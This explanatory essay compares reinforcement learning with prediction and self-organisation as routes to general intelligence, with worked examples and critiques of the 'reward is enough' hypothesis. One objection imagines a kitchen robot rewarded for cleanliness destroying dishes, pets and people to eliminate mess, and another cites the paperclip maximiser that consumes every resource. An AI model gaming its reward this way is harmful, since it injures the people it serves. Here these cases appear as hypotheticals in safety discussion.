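# Can reward alone produce general intelligence? Reinforcement learning compared with prediction and self-organisation

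## Reward, prediction and self-organisation as ways to learn

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system improves by trial and error, guided by a reward, a number that measures how well it is doing. Today's language models also learn from reward, but only after a long first stage of learning to predict text. Researchers disagree about which kind of learning the models' intelligence comes from, and they have a similar disagreement about animals and people.

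*Reward is enough* (Silver, Singh and colleagues, 2021) uses a kitchen robot as an example. Suppose the robot has cameras, microphones, a loudspeaker and arms. Nobody labels its pictures, teaches it words or shows it how to wash a plate. Besides raw sights and sounds, it receives only a number that goes up when the kitchen is cleaner. Could such a robot, given enough time, learn to recognise plates, follow what people around it are saying, plan an afternoon's work and reason about a blocked drain? Or would most of these abilities have to come from another source, such as learning to predict what its cameras will show next, with reward only directing those abilities towards washing dishes?

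### Learning from reward

Reinforcement learning splits the world into an agent, which makes the decisions, and an environment, which is everything else. On the definition that Silver and colleagues use, even the robot's arms belong to the environment. Agent and environment then take turns:

1. The agent receives an observation, such as a camera image.
2. Its policy picks an action. The policy is a rule, usually a neural network, that turns what the agent has observed so far into a choice, often by giving each possible action a probability.
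3. The environment changes in response, and the agent receives a new observation and a reward.
4. From time to time a learning algorithm uses the record of these steps to adjust the policy.

The reward can be 0 almost all the time. An agent that plays Go might get 0 after every move except the last, then +1 for a win or −1 for a loss.

What the agent tries to maximise is the total reward still to come, and not just the next one. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, defines this total, the return, as

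$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$ and $\gamma$ (the discount factor) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward of 1 that lies 15 steps away is worth 0.86 now, and one that lies 17 steps away is worth 0.84, so the agent has a mild reason to hurry. With $\gamma = 0$ it would care about nothing beyond the present step.

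There are many algorithms for raising the return. One of the simplest, REINFORCE, belongs to a family called policy-gradient methods, and its core is a single update:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \eta\,(G - b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the adjustable numbers (weights) in the policy $\pi$, $a$ is the action the agent took in situation $s$, $G$ is the return that followed, $b$ is a baseline such as the average return, and $\eta$ sets the step size. Moving the weights a small step in the direction of the gradient $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$ makes the action more likely. The update therefore makes an action more likely if its return was above the baseline and less likely if it was below.

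For example, a robot can scrub a greasy pan at once, for a return of 1, or soak it first, for a return of 3. Its policy has a score for each action. Both scores start at 0, and the softmax function converts them into probabilities of 50% each. The average return is then 2, which serves as the baseline, and $\eta$ is 0.4. If the robot soaks the pan, the return is 1 above the baseline, so the score for soaking rises by 0.2, the score for scrubbing falls by 0.2, and the probability of soaking rises to about 60%. If the robot scrubs instead, the return is 1 below the baseline, and the scores change by the same amounts in the same directions, so the probability of soaking again rises to about 60%.

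Without the baseline, a positive return raises the probability of the action and a negative one lowers it, as *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) explains. The robot would therefore scrub more often after a return of 1, even though that was the worse of its two results. It would still learn to prefer soaking in the long run, because a return of 3 raises an action's probability more than a return of 1 does, but the learning would be noisier.

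The agent has to find out how good an action is by trying it, because the formula doesn't specify the correct action. When the only reward comes at the end of a long game, it scales the update for every move, so the blunders in a won game become more likely along with the good moves. The agent must play many games before the updates separate the good moves from the blunders.

A value function, which is a learned estimate of the return to expect from a given situation, helps with this by letting the agent judge a move before the game is over. In noughts and crosses, a learner can keep a table with its estimated chance of winning from each position, starting at 0.5 for positions whose outcome it doesn't yet know. After each move, it shifts the estimate for the earlier position a little towards the estimate for the later one. If the earlier position stands at 0.5 and the later one at 0.9, a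 step size of 0.1 moves the earlier estimate to 0.54. Over many games, wins and losses come to affect the estimates for earlier positions, all the way back to the openings. A value function also makes a good baseline $b$, since a move then gets credit for turning out better than the agent expected from that position.

A value function is itself a prediction, but only of reward. This matters for defining "reward alone".

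### Learning by prediction

In self-supervised learning, a system learns to predict some parts of its data from other parts. It needs no reward and usually takes no actions. The best-known example is the language model, which takes text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of a word). In an example from *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026), a model given "So long and thanks for" assigns 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

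Suppose the text goes on with "all". The training algorithm then computes the cross-entropy loss, which for a single token is just the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the right answer:

$$L = -\log p(\text{next token} \mid \text{text so far})$$

With natural logarithms, the loss here is −log 0.44, or about 0.82. If the next word had been "that", the loss would have been −log 0.08, or about 2.53. The loss measures surprise, and it would be zero only if the model had given the right word a probability of 1. Training averages the loss over all the positions in a long text and adjusts the weights to reduce that average. Here that means raising the probability of "all" and, because the probabilities must add up to 1, lowering the others. At the next position, the model receives the true preceding text, whatever it predicted before. Jurafsky and Martin call the method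 self-supervised because the text already contains the next word, so nobody has to label anything.

The same idea works when the model predicts a hidden word in the middle of a sentence from the words on both sides, or when the data are video frames instead of words. Researchers say a system has a world model if it learns to predict what will happen around it, including the effects of its own actions.

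Prediction and policy gradients use almost the same mathematics to update the weights. Both calculate the change that would make a particular output more likely. In prediction, that output is the token that actually came next, and the update always makes it more likely. In reinforcement learning, it is the action the agent tried, and the return determines the size of the update and whether it makes that action more or less likely.

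Many systems combine learning signals. Semi-supervised learning, for example, uses a small set of examples that people have labelled, such as photographs tagged with the name of the object, and a much larger unlabelled set. It counts as prediction in this dispute because the system still learns by matching answers, not by acting and receiving a score.

Language models are a more complicated mixture. Jurafsky and Martin describe three stages of training. Pretraining is next-word prediction on a very large amount of text, and it produces a base model. Instruction tuning uses the same cross-entropy loss, but on requests paired with good responses. In the third stage, people mark the better of two responses, and reinforcement learning or a related method makes the model more likely to produce the kind they preferred. The stages after pretraining are called post-training. We can't tell from a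 list of a chatbot's abilities which stage produced them.

### Self-organisation

Structure can also form with no target and no score. The classic example is Hebbian learning, named after the psychologist Donald Hebb, in which a connection between two neurons grows stronger when both are active together:

$$\Delta w = \eta\, x\, y$$

The strength $w$ of the connection between two neurons changes by $\eta x y$, where $x$ is the activity of the sending neuron, $y$ is the activity of the receiving neuron, and $\eta$ is a small step size. If both activities are 1 and $\eta$ is 0.1, the strength increases by 0.1. If either neuron is silent, the strength doesn't change. The rule is local, meaning that each connection's change depends only on the activity of the two neurons it joins, not on any signal about how well the whole network is performing.

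The network still ends up reflecting the world around it. Inputs that tend to occur together strengthen their connections to the same neuron, and that neuron comes to respond to the combination. (Left to itself the plain rule makes connections grow without limit, so working versions add something to hold them in check.)

Teuvo Kohonen's self-organising map adds competition between neurons. A sheet of artificial neurons receives an input, say a colour, and the neuron that matches it best wins. The winner and its neighbours on the sheet then adjust to match that colour a little better, while distant neurons stay the same. After many colours, the neurons that match reds lie near those that match oranges and far from those that match blues, though no one specified which colours are similar. The encyclopedia article *Kohonen network* describes earlier models of this kind as only weakly self-organising,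 and credits Kohonen with the crucial step of separating the competition from the mechanism that limits learning to the winner's neighbourhood.

Writers use "self-organisation" in two senses. Often it means little more than unsupervised learning, which is learning without labels. Negnevitsky (2002), in *Artificial neural networks*, puts both Hebbian learning and Kohonen's map under that heading, and next-word prediction could almost go there too, since it also needs no labels. Other writers use the term in a stronger sense, for a system with no objective, in which parts react to their neighbours and the whole doesn't maximise or minimise anything. Hebbian learning fits the weaker sense better. If the growth of its weights is limited, the rule finds the direction along which the inputs vary most. This can be expressed mathematically as a quantity that the neuron maximises, even though nothing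 in the network computes it.

### General intelligence and the three claims

For Silver and colleagues, a system is generally intelligent if it can achieve many kinds of goals and adapt to the situation it is in. People, for instance, can get about by swimming or skiing, and communicate by writing or sign language, depending on the circumstances. Most people in the dispute mean something similar, and they include achieving goals in new situations.

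Defining intelligence as the ability to achieve goals favours reward, since reward is a way of expressing goals. Goertzel (2021), in *The General Theory of General Intelligence*, treats skill at achieving goals as one aspect of intelligent systems, alongside joy, growth and choice, and holds that intelligence is open-ended and has no single measure. Someone who takes that view could accept that an agent achieves every goal it is given and still say that it lacks something.

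The claim that reward is enough for general intelligence can mean at least three things, and people often cite evidence for one as evidence for another.

The explanatory claim is that the abilities of intelligent beings can be understood as serving reward. An ability that people or animals reliably have, but that no plausible reward in their surroundings would favour, would count against it. The reward has to be plausible because, as Silver and colleagues themselves point out, one can make up a reward to fit any behaviour.

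The sole-signal claim holds that an agent can learn these abilities when reward is the only thing its learning optimises. The claim would be in doubt if reward-only agents, despite ample experience, kept failing to learn some ability in worlds where it increases reward, while agents with another training signal learned it there.

The added-signal claim is that reward can add new abilities to a system that first learned by prediction. The claim would lose support if researchers found that base models, given enough attempts, can already do whatever they do after training on reward.

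One of these claims can be true without the others. In another example from Silver and colleagues, a newborn gazelle may have to run from a lion before it has had any chance to learn about lions. Running helps it survive, which fits the explanatory claim, but the gazelle did not learn to run away by being rewarded for it. Similarly, if a language model gets better at mathematics after training on reward, the result is relevant to the added-signal claim but hardly at all to the sole-signal claim, because the model had already read a large part of the web.

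The reward hypothesis, which Richard Sutton put forward in 2004, holds that any goal can be expressed as maximising the expected sum of a reward. *Reward 2022* (2022), a set of lecture slides, shows it next to the reward-is-enough hypothesis, a separate idea about the abilities that come from pursuing such a goal. Someone could accept the reward hypothesis and still doubt that maximising reward produces language.

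Finally, "reward alone" can mean that reward is an agent's only goal or that it is the agent's only training signal. An agent whose only goal is reward may still find prediction useful. Murphy describes a class of methods, model-based reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns how its environment behaves and uses this model to choose actions. If the kitchen robot works this way, it learns to predict its camera images, thousands of pixels at a time, and plans its cleaning with the resulting model. Cleanliness is still its only goal, but it also learns from errors in predicting pixels, which may cause most of the changes to its weights.

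The sole-signal claim, as worded above, is about the training signal. It allows value functions, since they predict only reward, but not a separate loss on camera images. Silver and colleagues' conjecture about learning agents is looser. They allow an agent to maximise reward "indirectly", by learning representations and models and by planning, and they don't say how much of the learning these may account for. If a robot with a world model of this kind became generally intelligent, their conjecture would have come true, but the sole-signal claim would still be open.

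## The case that maximising reward is enough

Silver and colleagues hypothesise that intelligence and its various abilities, in animals and machines alike, serve to maximise reward. This is a version of the explanatory claim. They also conjecture that an agent will become generally intelligent if it is good at learning by trial and error to maximise reward and lives in a rich environment. This is close to the sole-signal claim, but less strict about what else the agent may learn along the way.

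The argument has four steps:

1. In a rich environment, such as the natural world, an agent can earn a lot of reward only if it has many abilities, including perception, memory, planning and dealing with others.
2. Any behaviour that maximises reward in such an environment must therefore show those abilities.
3. The choice of reward matters little, because very different rewards call for much the same abilities.
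4. Learning by trial and error is the most general way to maximise reward, and the one that scales best.

Steps 1 to 3 support the hypothesis, and adding step 4 gives the conjecture.

For the first two steps, Silver and colleagues use the example of a squirrel whose only reward is not being hungry. It has to recognise good nuts, handle them, decide where to bury them, remember the places, and mislead other squirrels that might steal them. We don't need to suppose that the squirrel has a separate goal for each ability, since they all help to keep it fed. Silver and colleagues think this explains more than the usual approach of studying each ability as a separate task. A researcher who studies how animals tell crocodiles from logs learns what the ability does, while reward explains why an animal would have it. A single goal would also explain how the abilities come to work together.

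For the third step, they imagine an agent that gets +1 whenever it collects a round pebble. At first it needs only to recognise pebbles and find its way to a beach. To collect more, it would benefit from understanding how tides move pebbles, storing pebbles, persuading people to help, and using vehicles. Eventually the agent might quarry and shape new pebbles, or build a corporation that collects them. If maximising even such a simple reward requires so many abilities, they argue, nobody needs to design a special reward for general intelligence.

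The argument depends heavily on the agent maximising its reward, rather than just earning some. An agent that walks along the beach and picks up every round pebble it sees earns a steady reward with few abilities. It would collect far more by building a corporation, but that might take months of negotiating, during which it would collect fewer. Since a learner usually improves by making small changes to what it already does, it might never get past picking up pebbles itself. The first three steps could therefore all be true of the best possible behaviour, even if a real learner never reached it.

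Silver and colleagues partly allow for this. Their conjecture is about powerful learners, and they say a good agent may need algorithms nobody has discovered yet. They offer no theoretical guarantee of sample efficiency, or how much a learner gains from a given amount of experience. How quickly abilities appear and how far they develop will depend on the environment, the algorithm and the assumptions built into the agent. Silver and colleagues also accept that learning will fail in some artificial environments.

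In *Can reinforcement learning learn itself?*, Alexander illustrates how much experience this might take with an imaginary agent that knows nothing. It receives arithmetic questions in English and can reply with any string of characters. Asked for 1 + 1, it answers "ygHw" and gets a reward of −1. The agent takes millions of turns to make a lucky guess and earn its first +1, and billions more to work out what the questions are about.

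Silver and colleagues favour trial and error mainly because nobody can prepare an agent for everything. A person might be born in the Arctic or in Africa, face polar bears or lions, build with ice or mud, hunt or farm, go blind or deaf. No agent could hold the knowledge needed for all these possible lives, so each has to learn what its own life requires.

### Why not prediction or imitation?

Silver and colleagues also consider whether anything other than reward could be enough for intelligence. They say prediction can help an agent understand its experience but isn't enough for it to choose what to do. A system that could forecast everything in a kitchen would still have no reason to wash a plate. This argument shows that prediction needs some addition to produce goal-directed behaviour, but not that the addition must account for much of the learning. People who think prediction is the main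 source of intelligence can accept that a small amount of reward, or a plain instruction, sets the goal.

Silver and colleagues make a similar point about language. By 2021, models that predicted text had made great progress on grammar, summarising and dialogue. But people also use language to achieve goals. A salesperson adapts what they say to make more sales, and people facing a new disease may need to work out how best to talk about it. Silver and colleagues doubt that any collection of text could cover all such needs in advance.

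"Reward is enough" accepts that a system with enough human data might acquire every human ability by imitation. It objects that such a system could be limited to what people already do, and that human data can't prepare it for non-human goals in non-human environments. It makes a similar objection to offline learning, which uses only a fixed record of past behaviour. A large data set of squirrels collecting nuts, for example, is unlikely to show how to build a nut harvester. The example is less convincing for a record as varied as the web, which includes engineering textbooks. But an agent that acts for itself has another advantage, because it can test the particular things it's unsure about.

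Another candidate is the theory that brains minimise surprise. Silver and colleagues accept that this could produce several natural abilities, but say that it cannot direct an agent towards many different goals. It might therefore fail to produce abilities that particular goals require, such as the social skill needed to find a mate or the tactics needed for checkmate.

Reward is only one number per step, which may seem too little to learn from. Silver and colleagues reply that an agent can use other signals to help it maximise reward, including its value function, predictions of what it will observe, and the behaviour of others. This is a reasonable answer, but the more the agent learns from these predictions, the closer their position comes to that of their opponents.

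### Is the argument circular?

In TechTalks' *Building artificial intelligence*, Herbert Roitblat thinks that Silver and colleagues' argument is circular. He says they define intelligence as the ability to achieve goals, measure success at goals by reward, and then explain intelligence by the maximisation of reward. He compares this to a joke in Molière, in which a student explains that opium makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

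By definition, an agent that maximises its reward is good at achieving that goal. But the definitions don't imply that a first-rate pebble collector must be able to talk, since the best one could turn out to be a dredging machine that understands nothing. Silver and colleagues claim that abilities will appear when the reward is for something else, which they distinguish from rewarding an ability directly, for example by giving an agent a reward for each grammatical sentence.

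Roitblat's argument is stronger when he asks for evidence. Much of the 2021 paper describes how an ability would be useful and infers that reward can account for it. He cites the biologists Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin, who in 1979 criticised assuming that every feature of an organism is there for a purpose. Their example was the decorated spandrels of St Mark's in Venice, the roughly triangular spaces between its arches. Such spaces are unavoidable in a building with arches of that kind, even though they look as if the architect planned them for the decoration. Some mental abilities may likewise be by-products of others, and showing that an ability is useful doesn't rule this out. Each by-product would be an exception to the explanatory claim, but it would weaken the conjecture much less, because an agent that gets an ability as a side effect of pursuing reward still has it.

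### Behaviourism and economic man

According to *Reward is not enough* (Glukhov, 2022), the idea that maximising reward is enough repeats the mistakes of two older theories, one of which is the economists' view that people rationally maximise wealth. Glukhov argues that the typical innovator can expect little or no gain, since most of the benefit goes to the rest of society, and that many criminals would earn more over their lives from lawful work. If people maximised reward, fewer would innovate or commit crimes.

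One reply is that reward in reinforcement learning need not be money. An innovator may find the work itself rewarding, and a criminal may never have had the chance to learn what an ordinary career would bring. Glukhov anticipates part of this reply. He says that once "calling" and "personal fulfillment" count as rewards, it becomes impossible to identify what entrepreneurs are maximising. This is a serious problem for the explanatory claim, because a reward chosen after the fact can fit any behaviour. To test the claim, researchers would need to measure what a person or animal finds rewarding independently of the behaviour they want to explain. The conjecture about machines doesn't have this problem, since an engineer writes down the reward before the learning starts.

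The other theory is behaviourism, the programme of B. F. Skinner and others to explain behaviour by an organism's history of rewards and punishments. Silver and colleagues say their view is different because a reinforcement learning agent can build and use an internal state. Glukhov answers that behaviourists never denied inner states and only treated them as secondary. But treating them as secondary is an important difference. On the account he quotes, behaviourism declined mainly because it tried to explain behaviour without referring to thinking. Researchers can explain a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour by its memories, predictions and plans.

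Glukhov's best objection is about the kitchen robot. He writes that a robot rewarded for cleanliness might destroy all the sources of mess, including the dishes, the pets, the children and their parents. This casts doubt on step 1. Silver and colleagues say that the robot would need language to predict future mess from conversation, and social intelligence to encourage the children to make less of it. If the robot can get rid of the children, it needs neither. The example isn't evidence that reward can't produce intelligence, because the robot would still need to see and plan very well. But the abilities needed to maximise a reward depend on which shortcuts are available, and that is hard to know in advance.

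### Does reward have anything to select from?

Roitblat also argues in the TechTalks essay that reward can only select among actions that already exist. A mouse thrown into a cave doesn't learn to fly and use sonar like a bat. He says an animal's possible actions come from evolution and a machine's from its programmers. Even AlphaZero, the program that taught itself Go and chess by playing against itself, started with the rules of the game, a way to represent the board and a method for searching through moves.

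This objection is right about the most basic actions, but a learner can combine them into behaviour that nobody designed. A robot with ten elementary movements can perform 10²⁰ different sequences of twenty movements, and it can find new ones by trying variations and keeping those that earn more reward. But if only one sequence earned any reward, a robot that tried a million random sequences per second would need about three million years, on average, to find it. It would get there much faster if it received some reward for partial progress or already knew something about the task. The objection is therefore best understood as one about how much experience an agent needs, and Silver and colleagues offer no guarantee about that.

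Alexander suggests designing reinforcement learning agents as a harder test than Go. This takes intelligence, so a generally intelligent machine should be able to do it. He leaves open whether any environment's rewards would lead an agent to learn this skill, but thinks we should answer that question before concluding that reinforcement learning leads directly to general intelligence. He also warns against the quick argument that reward must be enough because people are themselves reward-maximising agents. If the body is part of the environment, as Silver and colleagues hold, then so is the brain, and it is unclear what would be left to be the agent.

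### Can one number express every goal?

Other critics accept that intelligence serves reward but deny that a single number is enough to represent that reward. People and animals want many things at once, and Vamplew, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Scalar reward is not enough*, argue that an intelligent agent needs a separate reward for each objective. Silver and colleagues had said that one number can represent a weighted combination of objectives, but Vamplew and colleagues reply that weighted sums can miss good compromises.

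Suppose the kitchen robot can spend the evening in one of three ways. Scrubbing everything scores 10 for cleanliness and 0 for quiet, doing nothing scores 0 for cleanliness and 10 for quiet, and gentle wiping scores 4 for each. The family judges an evening by whichever score is lower, so it prefers gentle wiping. If the robot's reward gives cleanliness a weight of $w$ and quiet a weight of $1-w$, scrubbing is worth $10w$ and doing nothing is worth $10(1-w)$. At least one of these is 5 or more, while gentle wiping is always worth 4, so no weights would make the robot choose gentle wiping.

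A simple fix is to give the robot a reward at the end of the evening equal to the lower of the two scores. This reward is still a single number, and it makes gentle wiping the best choice. The example therefore shows a limit of weighted sums, not of single numbers in general.

Vamplew and colleagues have a better argument about what happens when goals change. A robot that receives separate scores, including one for noise, can learn how noisy each routine is even in a week when nobody minds the noise, so it can adapt at once when a baby arrives. If it receives only a combined reward that leaves out noise, it can learn about noise only from something other than reward, such as its microphones.

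Vamplew and colleagues also argue that animals have no single reward. Pain calls for an immediate response while hunger can wait for hours, and food is worth more to a hungry animal than to a thirsty one. Evolution selects for reproductive success, but the animals it produced pursue many goals. A defender could answer that a single reward number can depend on the state of the body, so that water brings more reward when the animal is thirsty. Whether brains compute such a number is a separate question, and Vamplew and colleagues cite Steven Byrnes's description of the brain as having several kinds of learning signal.

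They concede, however, that a single reward is enough for acquiring knowledge, for imitation, and for developing and using some form of language, though not for the full complexity of human language. They worry most about safety. The pebble collector reminds them of the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary superintelligence that consumes all available resources to make paperclips. They expect people to make mistakes when specifying a machine's goals, and think that separate objectives would make those mistakes easier to find and correct. In giving this reason not to build such an agent, they assume that it would be intelligent.

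Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) give a mathematical version of the question in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. A Markov reward depends only on the agent's latest step, such as its current state and action. They prove that no such reward can express certain tasks, including some very small ones.

Here is a kitchen version of one of their examples. The robot wipes the chopping board, then the plates, then the board again, and so on. It has a red cloth and a blue cloth. The family doesn't mind which cloth it uses for which job, as long as it doesn't use the same one for both. A Markov reward for this task consists of four numbers: $b_R$ and $b_B$ for wiping the board with the red or blue cloth, and $p_R$ and $p_B$ for the plates. The two acceptable policies earn $b_R + p_B$ and $b_B + p_R$ per round. The two unacceptable ones earn $b_R + p_R$ and $b_B + p_B$. But

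$$(b_R + p_B) + (b_B + p_R) = (b_R + p_R) + (b_B + p_B)$$

If both acceptable policies earned more than both unacceptable ones, the left side would be larger than the right. The two sides are equal, so no choice of rewards can rank the policies this way.

Abel and colleagues also generated random tasks in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and found that in nearly every setting reward could not express some of the tasks. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) adds the example of rock, paper, scissors, where no Markov reward makes playing the three moves with equal probability the only best policy. If a mixture of moves earns the most reward, each move in it must earn as much on its own, so always playing rock would do just as well.

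The cloth problem disappears if the robot can observe which cloth it used last, because the designer can then subtract a point for using the same one again. Similarly, always playing rock becomes worse than mixing moves if the opponent remembers past rounds and learns to play paper. Silver and colleagues have this kind of environment in mind when they say an agent may need to act randomly to avoid exploitation.

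*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines which goals a reward can express. It treats a goal as a set of preferences between possible histories, including gambles in which chance decides which history occurs. A Markov reward can express the goal if and only if the preferences meet five conditions.

| Condition | What it requires | A goal that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
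| Completeness | Of any two outcomes, one is better or they are equally good | Treating justice and mercy as impossible to compare |
| Transitivity | If A is better than B, and B than C, then A is better than C | Preferences that go round in a circle |
| Independence | Mixing two options with the same chance of a third doesn't change which is better | Keeping average breakages below a limit |
| Continuity | Some gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as the middle one | Giving safety absolute priority over speed |
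| Temporal indifference | Putting the same step before two futures multiplies the difference in their value by a factor between 0 and 1 | Never using the same cloth for both jobs |

The first four are the classic conditions that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave for rational choice under risk. Independence fails if the robot may break at most one plate a day on average and should wash as many dishes as possible within that limit. Washing 50 dishes and breaking one plate is then better than washing 100 and breaking two, which is over the limit. But if each option comes with a 50% chance that the robot stays switched off, the 100-dish option averages 50 dishes and one broken plate, which is allowed, while the 50-dish option averages only 25 dishes. The preference reverses, because the 100-dish option is now better.

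Temporal indifference is new in this form. It means that the value $u$ of a history that starts with step $t$ and continues with $h$ has the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h)$$

where $r(t)$ is the reward for the step and $\gamma(t)$ is a discount factor that can vary from step to step. The cloth task breaks this condition because using the red cloth on the board makes blue better for the plates, while using the blue cloth makes red better. If the reward may depend on the whole history, the first four conditions are enough, but the agent or its designer may then need to remember everything that has happened.

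These results affect the explanatory claim more than the conjecture that abilities would emerge from reward. If some people refuse to trade safety for speed at any rate, then no single reward describes what they are after, and we can't explain their abilities as a means of maximising one. The conjecture requires only that some rewards we can write down call for a wide range of abilities, and the pebble reward is easy to write down. Abel and colleagues deliberately leave learning aside, and suggest studying in future work whether reward can produce the right kinds of cognition.

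### From one reward to an "era of experience"

Four years later, Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, turned the argument into a programme for the whole field. They divide recent AI into three eras. In the era of simulation, agents learned by reinforcement in games and other closed worlds, but didn't progress to open-ended problems in the real world. In the era of human data, language models became far more general by learning from what people had written, but lost the ability to discover knowledge for themselves. In the coming era of experience, they expect agents to get most of their data from their own interaction with the world.

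Silver and Sutton expect these agents to differ from the chatbots of early 2025 in four ways. They will learn continuously over months or years, instead of starting afresh with each conversation. They will act through computers, instruments and robots as well as through dialogue. They will plan and reason in ways that need not resemble human thought. Their rewards will be what Silver and Sutton call grounded, meaning that they come from the consequences of the agents' actions. For example, a person who reports how a cake tasted is giving a grounded reward, while an expert who marks the recipe after reading it is judging in advance. They argue that judging in advance limits what an agent can learn, because the agent can't discover ideas that its human judges fail to appreciate.

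Their example of the transition is AlphaProof, a program that proves theorems and reached medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. It began with about a hundred thousand human proofs and then generated a hundred million more through reinforcement learning. Because it started from human proofs, it is better evidence for the added-signal claim than for the claim that reward can do everything.

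In their 2025 essay, Silver and Sutton are more cautious about a single fixed reward. They still mention the argument that one reward might be enough for broad intelligence, but say that this doesn't seem to fit a general-purpose system that users can steer. They suggest that a neural network could calculate the reward from signals in the environment, depending on what the user wants. The reward might combine heart rate, sleep and steps taken for a user who wants to get fitter, or use exam results for someone learning Spanish. The user's satisfaction would then correct the network over time. The agent still receives one number, but the way it is calculated can change with the user's goals, which partly answers Vamplew and colleagues. Silver and Sutton hope that people could correct a bad reward before an agent did serious harm, though they admit there is no guarantee of perfect alignment.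 They also accept that people would have fewer chances to intervene if agents acted on their own for long periods.

They also say that experience can include people, since a dog learns entirely from experience and its owner is part of it. The 2021 paper had already listed teachers and libraries among the things an agent might encounter. An agent could therefore read a whole library without contradicting their hypothesis. It would stop being a test of the sole-signal claim only if it were also trained to predict the text.

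Sutton presented these ideas in what Amii's *The Era of Experience & The Age of Design* (2025) describes as his first large public presentation since he received the Turing Award. He has since founded Oak Lab with his former student Khurram Javed to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, they explain their "big world hypothesis", which holds that the world is so much more complex than any agent or simulator that an agent's knowledge can only be approximate, and the agent has to keep updating it. For the same reason, they call synthetic data (training data that computers generate) "a big mistake".

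This extends the 2021 argument about the Arctic and Africa, and is a good argument for agents that keep learning after their designers release them, but it gives little guidance on what they should learn from. An agent that constantly updated its predictions of what it would see next would also be adapting to a big world, with or without reward. Sutton himself doesn't dismiss prediction from text, and puts language models at roughly a quarter of intelligence. He thinks ideas from a method called continual backpropagation can stop neural networks from forgetting old skills as they learn new ones. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning, stays coherent and runs on 20 watts.

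Silver left Google DeepMind to pursue the same general idea on a larger budget. *Ineffable Intelligence adds six "cofounders"* (Kahn, 2026) reports that his London company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to build superintelligence through reinforcement learning. In April 2026 it raised $1.1 billion in Europe's largest ever seed round, at a valuation of $5 billion. By September it had hired six people it calls cofounders, three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, a system that beat top players at the video game StarCraft II. The funding shows that investors take the conjecture seriously, but it isn't evidence that the conjecture is true.

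## The case that most intelligence comes from prediction

Silver and colleagues argued that a system that could forecast everything in a kitchen would still have no reason to wash a plate. Their opponents think forecasting is the hard part. They expect that once a system can predict what will happen, or what a knowledgeable person would write, it will need relatively little extra learning to do something useful.

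Prediction requires many different skills. Wei (2024), in *Intuitions on language models*, describes next-word prediction on large data as "massively multi-task learning". To predict the end of "three plates at £4 each cost £", a model needs arithmetic. To predict where a character in a story will look for her keys, it helps to keep track of where she thinks she left them. If a French recipe comes just before its English version, the model can predict the English much better by translating. Nobody sets these as separate tasks, but getting better at any of them lowers the same loss. Silver and colleagues make a similar argument for reward.

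### Prediction as compression

A predictor can also be used to compress data. If a model gives the next token a probability $p$, a program can store that token in

$$-\log_2 p \text{ bits}$$

and anyone with the same model can recover it. Likely tokens get short codes and unlikely ones get long codes.

Suppose a family keeps a diary of what its robot washes each evening, and the entry is always one of four words. A model that knows only how often each word occurs could use this code:

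| Word | Probability | Cost in bits | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| plates | 1/2 | 1 | 0 |
| pans | 1/4 | 2 | 10 |
| cups | 1/8 | 3 | 110 |
| bottles | 1/8 | 3 | 111 |

Each word takes 1.75 bits on average, so a thousand entries take about 1,750 bits. A model that gave all four words equal probability would need 2,000. Now suppose the diary also mentions what the family ate, and the washing-up always follows from the meal, with fried food leading to pans, for example. A model that has learned these connections might give the right word a probability of 0.99 every time. Each word would then take 0.0145 bits, and the thousand entries about 15 bits. To save the other 1,735 bits, the model had to learn something about what causes the washing-up.

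Fractions of a bit are possible because arithmetic coding encodes a long sequence as a whole. *Compression and Intelligence* (Greene, 2026) explains that the encoded sequence is within a couple of bits of the theoretical minimum length. The cross-entropy loss used to train language models is this minimum length averaged over tokens, except that it usually uses natural logarithms. In the earlier example, "all" had a probability of 0.44 and a loss of 0.82, which is 1.18 bits. Training a model to predict text therefore also trains it to compress text.

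Greene tried this with Qwen3, a family of open language models, on news articles from 2026, published after the models' release. Uncompressed text takes 8 bits per byte. The ordinary compression program gzip reduced this to 3.03 bits, the smallest Qwen3 model to 0.80, and a model over twenty times larger to 0.60.

These figures leave out the size of the model, which the receiver needs to decode the file. The smallest model takes up 600 megabytes, and the sample of news was only one megabyte. If we ignored the model's size, a program could "compress" any text to nothing by containing a copy of it. The sender can avoid sending the weights if both sides start with identical untrained models. The sender encodes a batch of text with its current model, the receiver decodes it, and both train on that batch in exactly the same way before moving on to the next. The total length of the compressed text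 is the sum of the losses during training, so it is short only if the model learns regularities early enough to use them on the remaining text. *tufazip* (He, 2026) used a version of this method, starting from a small pretrained model, to compress a billion bytes of Wikipedia to 105 million, including the starting weights and the decoder.

According to Weights & Biases' *OpenAI opens up about Pre-training GPT-4.5*, the team behind that model thought of pretraining as compression, and expected a model that predicts unseen data well to have discovered structure in it. But how much structure it needs to discover depends on the data. The loss measures only the number of bits, so saving a bit on a common phrase lowers it as much as saving a bit on a step in a proof.

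### Taxi routes without a map

蒋 (2026), in *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进*, describes a 2024 experiment in which researchers trained a language model on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The model learned to give sensible routes but did badly when the researchers required detours. 蒋 concludes that it had learned descriptions of journeys and lacked the mental map that lets a person think through alternatives.

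This is good evidence that a model can predict typical data well without fully representing what produced it. The compression argument may explain why. If one turn in a thousand comes after a detour, and knowing the whole map would save two bits at that turn, the map lowers the average loss by only 0.002 bits per turn, so training will make almost every other improvement first.

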